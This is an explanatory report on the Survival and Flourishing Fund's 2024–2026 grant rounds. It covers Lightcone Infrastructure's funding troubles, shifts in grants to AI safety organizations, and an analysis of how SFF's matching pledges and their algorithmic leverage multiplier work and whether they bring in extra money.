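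The same commenter thought Lightcone should charge its customers more. Until then, it had asked many of them for the most they would pay and charged the midpoint between that and its own cost. On average, organizers valued an event at twice its cost to Lightcone, so an event that cost Lightcone $100 was worth $200 to the organizer, who paid $150. Habryka used this to argue that Lighthaven produced $1.33 of value for every dollar of revenue. But many customers are charities that depend on the same small group of donors, so raising prices would partly move money from one grantee to another. MATS, which the 2024 round recommended for $639,000, provided about $1.2 million of Lighthaven's revenue in 2025 and has since made plans to move to its own space.

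### How Lightcone got through 2025

The fundraiser brought in just over $2 million of the $3 million. SFF and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, another grantmaker, gave more money in mid-2025, and Lightcone made the late interest payment without taking out a new loan. Habryka had predicted that the Infrastructure Fund would look favorably on an application from Lightcone, so its grant supports his claim about other funders.

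In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone, more than two and a half times the 2024 figure. All but $66,000 of it came from the Main Track. Lightcone had not received the full amount, because $500,000 depended on donations from others and Tallinn was still withholding half. SFF also recommended $1.2 million for four projects that receive grants through Lightcone's charitable status, including John Wentworth's research and the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, but that money does not add to Lightcone's own budget.

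By December 2025 Lightcone was raising money again. It needed about $2 million to continue as before, and Habryka expected to close Lightcone and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. He still described SFF as a great funder but one Lightcone couldn't rely on, for the same two reasons. The withholding had also halved the rate at which SFF would match donations, from 25 to 12.5 percent. By June 2026 Lightcone had raised $1.46 million of its $2 million goal on the donation platform Every.org.

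### What happened to other grantees

SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025, up from $19.01 million in 2024. Even so, several of the largest 2024 grantees received less, while some that had received little got far more.

| Grantee | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $505,000 | $2,035,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
| Palisade Research | $586,000 | $1,133,000 |
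| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | $565,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $289,000 |
| MATS Research | $639,000 | $289,000 |
| Apart Research | $294,000 | Not listed |
| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | Not listed |

Most of the 2025 money for MIRI and Palisade depended on outside donations. Without those, MIRI would receive $215,000, up from $54,000 in 2024, and Palisade would receive about $205,000, down from $586,000. The Center for AI Safety had already received $433,911 in speculation grants, more than its recommendation, and got nothing further from the round.

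The AI Futures Project forecasts how advanced AI might develop. In April 2025, a few months after SFF first recommended it for a grant, the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that drew millions of readers, including the US vice president. Lightcone built the website for about $100,000, less than it spent on salaries for the work, because the AI Futures Project was also short of money. *AI 2027* cost the two organizations about $750,000 in total. SFF's grant was large compared with that cost, but it was for general support, so it's hard to say how much it contributed to the scenario's success.

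MIRI's rise also shows that an applicant whose friends on one panel are recused can still do very well if it has a strong supporter on another. Two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were on the Main Track in 2025. That track gave MIRI only $46,000, while the Freedom Track gave it $1,561,000.

The 2025 list omits the Center for AI Policy, Apart Research and CeSIA, a French AI safety center recommended for $48,000 in 2024. The list names only successful applicants, so the three may have been rejected or may not have applied. Recommenders were still interested in the Center for AI Policy at the end of 2024, since an extra $10 million in that round would have brought it another $90,000.

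The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, recommended for $530,000 in 2024, became a program of Lightcone the following year. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the Long-Term Future Fund is shutting down, and some of its managers plan to continue making grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and a new program called Lightcone Commons. The closing fund's managers will oversee the distribution of up to three quarters of its remaining money, mainly through the first Lightcone Commons round. Lightcone now plays an important role in distributing other people's grants, after struggling to make its own interest payments.

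SFF's announcements of the 2024 and 2025 results do not assess what earlier grants achieved. When SFF published its simulation of a larger round, it asked to hear about any impact from sharing those recommendations, which is a narrower question. The closest thing to a public assessment of a 2024 grant is what the same organization received in 2025. This is weak evidence because none of the Main Track recommenders named in 2024 was named again in 2025, and a new panel may have had different preferences.

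## Matching pledges, first used in the 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced matching pledges in 2025 and described them as new in that round's results. No 2024 grantee received one. Pledges are sometimes credited to the 2024 round, possibly because SFF's combined list of grants marks them with the symbol ‡, which also appears in one 2024 row. In that row, the symbol only means that two charities shared the grant.

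With a matching pledge, the Funder promises to add money in proportion to what a grantee raises from other donors. Tallinn called the program an experiment to get applicants to fundraise more widely, because SFF's money was "getting ridiculously contested". The 2024 round had already left many good applicants short of funding. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) found a larger number of strong applications the following year, many from organizations that were outgrowing what SFF could fund.

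The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* lists five goals:

- diversify the funding of causes that SFF has traditionally supported
- make SFF's relationship with other donors clear, predictable and cooperative
- prompt people who are ready to donate more to do so
- let other donors' choices partly settle the size of a grantee's funding
- make grantees better at raising money and less dependent on the S-Process

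### What an applicant chooses

Asking for a pledge is optional. An applicant that wants one makes these choices:

- **Matching rate:** At 0.25x, the Funder adds $0.25 for each outside dollar. At 4x, the highest rate, the Funder adds $4.
- **Baseline:** This is how much the applicant wants as a standard grant before any of the money becomes conditional.
- **Fundraising target:** This is the amount of outside donations the applicant wants matched.
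- **Deadline:** The choices are December 31 of the year of the pledge, or the end of March, June or September of the next year.
- **Excluded donors:** An applicant with a regular large donor can exclude that donor's gifts and use the match to find new supporters.

A recommendation is a standard grant up to the baseline. The next portion, up to the target multiplied by the matching rate, is a pledge, and anything beyond that is again a standard grant. In SFF's example, the fictional Beta Institute asks for a baseline of $35,000, a 2x rate and a target of $50,000, so the first $35,000 is a standard grant, the next $100,000 is a pledge, and anything above $135,000 is a standard grant.

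| Total recommendation | Standard grant | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | None |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

SFF subtracts speculation grants from the standard part first. If the Beta Institute had already received a $20,000 speculation grant and was then recommended for $100,000 in the round, it would get another $15,000 outright and keep the full $65,000 matching pledge.

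The baseline works as insurance, because an applicant that sets it at zero may get nothing if its fundraising fails. But an applicant that sets it very high may never reach the pledge.

Grantees can claim part of a pledge without reaching their target. After each quarter, they send SFF their donation records, which SFF checks before the Funder pays. The minimum matching payment is $10,000 per quarter, which requires $10,000 in donations at a 1x match rate or $40,000 at 0.25x. The pledges are not legally binding, and the Funder has final approval.

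### How the algorithm rewards a match

Applicants that ask for a match get extra weight in the S-Process. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the software calculates this weight in six steps:

1. It works out what every applicant would receive if matching did not exist.
2. It values that funding using the recommenders' marginal value functions.
3. It values the funding again, now including the outside donations it attributes to the pledge. This step allows for the share of the pledge that the applicant is likely to claim.
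4. It divides the value from step 3 by the value from step 2 to get a "leverage multiplier". An applicant without a pledge has a multiplier of 1.
5. It multiplies every recommender's values for the applicant by this number.
6. It runs the allocation again with the new values.

Suppose step 1 gives an applicant $100,000, all of it would be a pledge, and the applicant will claim it in full. At a matching rate of r, this takes $100,000/r in outside donations. If every dollar is equally valuable, the multiplier is

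($100,000 + $100,000/r) / $100,000 = 1 + 1/r.

The multiplier is smaller when each additional dollar is worth less than the one before, because the outside donations come on top of the first $100,000. In the last column of the table, the assumed value of each additional dollar falls linearly to zero at $400,000.

| Matching rate | Outside donations needed | Multiplier if every dollar is equally valuable | Multiplier if value falls to zero at $400,000 |
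|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25x | $400,000 | 5 | 2.29 |
| 1x | $100,000 | 2 | 1.71 |
| 4x | $25,000 | 1.25 | 1.21 |

The drop is steepest at 0.25x, where the applicant ends up with $500,000 and has no use for the last $100,000.

A baseline also lowers the multiplier. With a $100,000 recommendation, the Beta Institute would need only $32,500 in donations to claim its $65,000 pledge, so its multiplier would be 1.325, compared with 1.5 if the whole sum were a pledge. Doubts about fundraising reduce the multiplier further. SFF's outline implies that unclaimed pledge money drops out of step 3. If so, an applicant that has an all-pledge recommendation at 1x and is likely to claim only half of it has a multiplier of 1 and gains nothing by asking for a pledge.

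The multiplier can reverse a recommender's own ranking. Someone who values the next $1,000 to one applicant at 6 and to another at 10 would normally fund the second. A multiplier of 2 on the first raises its value to 12, so it gets the money instead. Recommenders therefore need to understand the calculation, but in *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 recommender doubted that most of them did. He thought matching was a fine idea but called its implementation "a mess". SFF had explained the details only at the very end, he expected that several recommenders had kept the default settings, and applicants could not predict what opting in would do. Another recommender from the same round endorsed his critique.

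### What the 2025 round pledged

The 2025 round totaled $34.33 million, far above the planned $10 million to $20 million. The Freedom Track's three recommenders directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the Main Track's six, although SFF had planned only $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track. The Fairness Track directed $1.8 million. Recommenders often funded applications outside their own track's theme, and $18.91 million went to applicants that had flagged neither fairness nor freedom.

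Of the total, $8.83 million was new matching pledges to 29 organizations. Another $0.88 million came from speculation grants that SFF had already awarded but would pay only if the grantees met the matching requirements. Together, these conditional funds made up 28 percent of the round.

These were the seven largest pledges. The figures are from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's combined list, which includes conditional speculation grants in the pledges.

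| Grantee | Standard grant | Pledge | Rate | Outside donations needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | None | $1,607,000 | 1x | $1,607,000 | December 2025 |
| Palisade Research | $10,000 | $1,123,000 | 1x | $1,123,000 | March 2026 |
| PIBBSS | $20,000 | $994,000 | 1x | $994,000 | June 2026 |
| FAR AI | $200,000 | $719,000 | 0.25x | $2,876,000 | September 2026 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $60,000 | $696,000 | 0.25x | $2,784,000 | September 2026 |
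| Lightcone Infrastructure | $661,000 | $650,000 | 0.25x | $2,600,000 | March 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | $1,535,000 | $500,000 | 1x | $500,000 | June 2026 |

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, and FAR AI both do AI safety research. The original announcement listed MIRI's $215,000 speculation grant separately from its pledge, which made the grant appear not to depend on outside donations. On the combined list, MIRI's entire recommendation depends on them, as does all but $10,000 of Palisade's.

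Of the 29 organizations, 22 chose the default rate of 1x, four chose 0.25x, and none chose 4x. To claim the full $8.83 million, they would have had to raise $15.4 million in outside donations, including $9.1 million for the four at 0.25x. For 12 of the 29, the announcement shows no standard grant beyond the speculation grant they had already been awarded, so all their new money was conditional.

SFF has not published how much grantees claimed. MIRI earned its full match, which was about 17 percent of the conditional money. AI Safety Camp, a research training program, had at most $50,000 of its $110,000 pledge left to claim during its appeal for donations. Lightcone Infrastructure raised $1.46 million on Every.org. If all of that was eligible, it would earn 56 percent of Lightcone's pledge, before Tallinn's withholding. The $1.46 million excludes donations made elsewhere and may include some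 made after the deadline.

SFF also tried to attract donors without making its own money conditional. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million, much as SFF had done after the 2024 round. METR would have gained the most from the extra $15 million, receiving $1.21 million on top of the $548,000 the round recommended.

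### Does the match bring in extra money?

SFF argues that a $100,000 pledge that attracts another $100,000 does more good than a plain grant of $100,000. This depends on whether the pledge causes the donations, and the eligibility rules do not require evidence that it does. A gift counts if the money arrives between the announcement and the deadline, even if the donor promised it before the pledge existed or has never heard of the pledge. Gifts from individuals, foundations and companies can be matched, but gifts from SFF and the round's Funders cannot, even if they are made indirectly.

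Suppose the pledge caused only a fraction *a* of the outside donations. If every dollar is equally valuable, the multiplier at a matching rate of *r* should then be 1 + *a*/*r*. If *a* is one-fifth, the multiplier is 1.2 at a rate of 1x and 1.8 at 0.25x, compared with 2 and 5 under the basic calculation.

Low rates therefore exaggerate the benefit most, and they suit organizations that already expect large donations. A group that will get $400,000 from its regular supporters can ask for a 0.25x match, claim $100,000 without extra fundraising, and still get a large boost in the algorithm. SFF says step 3 takes "other factors" into account, which could include a discount for such cases, but the only factor it names is the share of the pledge the applicant will probably claim. There is no evidence that any of the four organizations at 0.25x chose the rate for this reason.

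A match can also draw donations away from other good projects. Many SFF grantees depend on the same donors, so a pledge to one may attract gifts that would otherwise have gone to another. SFF's outline of the calculation does not mention subtracting those lost donations.

The best argument for the program is that, under SFF's rules, a grantee gets no matching money for donations it fails to raise. In some other matching campaigns, the sponsor would pay the full amount anyway. A donor to an SFF grantee that is still short of its target can therefore expect to bring in more of Tallinn's money, whether or not the match was the reason for the gift. This is an advantage if the donor would rather fund the grantee than whatever Tallinn would otherwise fund.

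MIRI's appeal is the best-documented case. MIRI (2025) announced its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million and a 1:1 match on the first $1.6 million. Donations came in slowly at first. One supporter calculated that MIRI was on course to lose most of the match, publicized the appeal and gave about $1,000. Another suspected that MIRI had larger donors ready to step in if the appeal fell short, so small donations would not affect the match.

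According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), individual supporters gave $1,802,437, and the match raised the total to $3,409,437, MIRI's best fundraising result to date. The donations exceeded what the match required by $195,437, so no single gift smaller than that changed what Tallinn owed, although donors could not have known this when they gave.

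It is hard to say how much the match increased donations. MIRI had no recent fundraiser for comparison, and it had shifted from technical research to warning the public about superintelligent AI since its last one. Yudkowsky and Soares had also published a book on the subject that September, which probably brought in some donors regardless of the match.

The pledge's effect is more doubtful for the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz told donors that the group needed no money for the time being because private donations and its SFF grant had left it comfortably funded. If the group claimed its $500,000 pledge, some of the donations that counted toward it would probably have come without the match.

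The program is easier to justify as a way to make grantees less dependent on SFF. A group that finds new supporters is safer the next time a recommender loses interest, even if those supporters would otherwise have given elsewhere. But fundraising takes time from other work, and Mowshowitz argues that constantly having to raise money and justify one's existence distracts people and distorts what they do. His point was about grants in general, but it applies especially to groups whose new money is all conditional.

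### Pledges in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund continued the program in 2026 and added three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It planned to distribute $2 million to $4 million in each and to announce their results by the end of November. The main round's $63.64 million was far above the estimated $14 million to $28 million.

The main round's list includes 39 matching pledges worth about $9.0 million. They make up 14 percent of the round, half the 2025 share, but all of them come from Tallinn's part of the money and none from Moskovitz's. Tallinn's part was about $34 million, nearly the same as the year before, and pledges made up about a quarter of it, so he used matching about as much as in 2025. METR received the largest pledge, $1,426,000, along with a standard grant of $775,000.

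Moskovitz's arrival may make pledges harder to claim. If SFF applies its rule on Funders as written, gifts directly or indirectly from him no longer earn a match, and his foundation has been the largest source of money for AI safety. Grantees would have to raise more of their matched donations from other donors, which is closer to what Tallinn wanted from the experiment.

Tallinn has also used matching outside the grant rounds. SFF's sister organization, Survival and Flourishing Corp, is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security before they deploy new models. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million.
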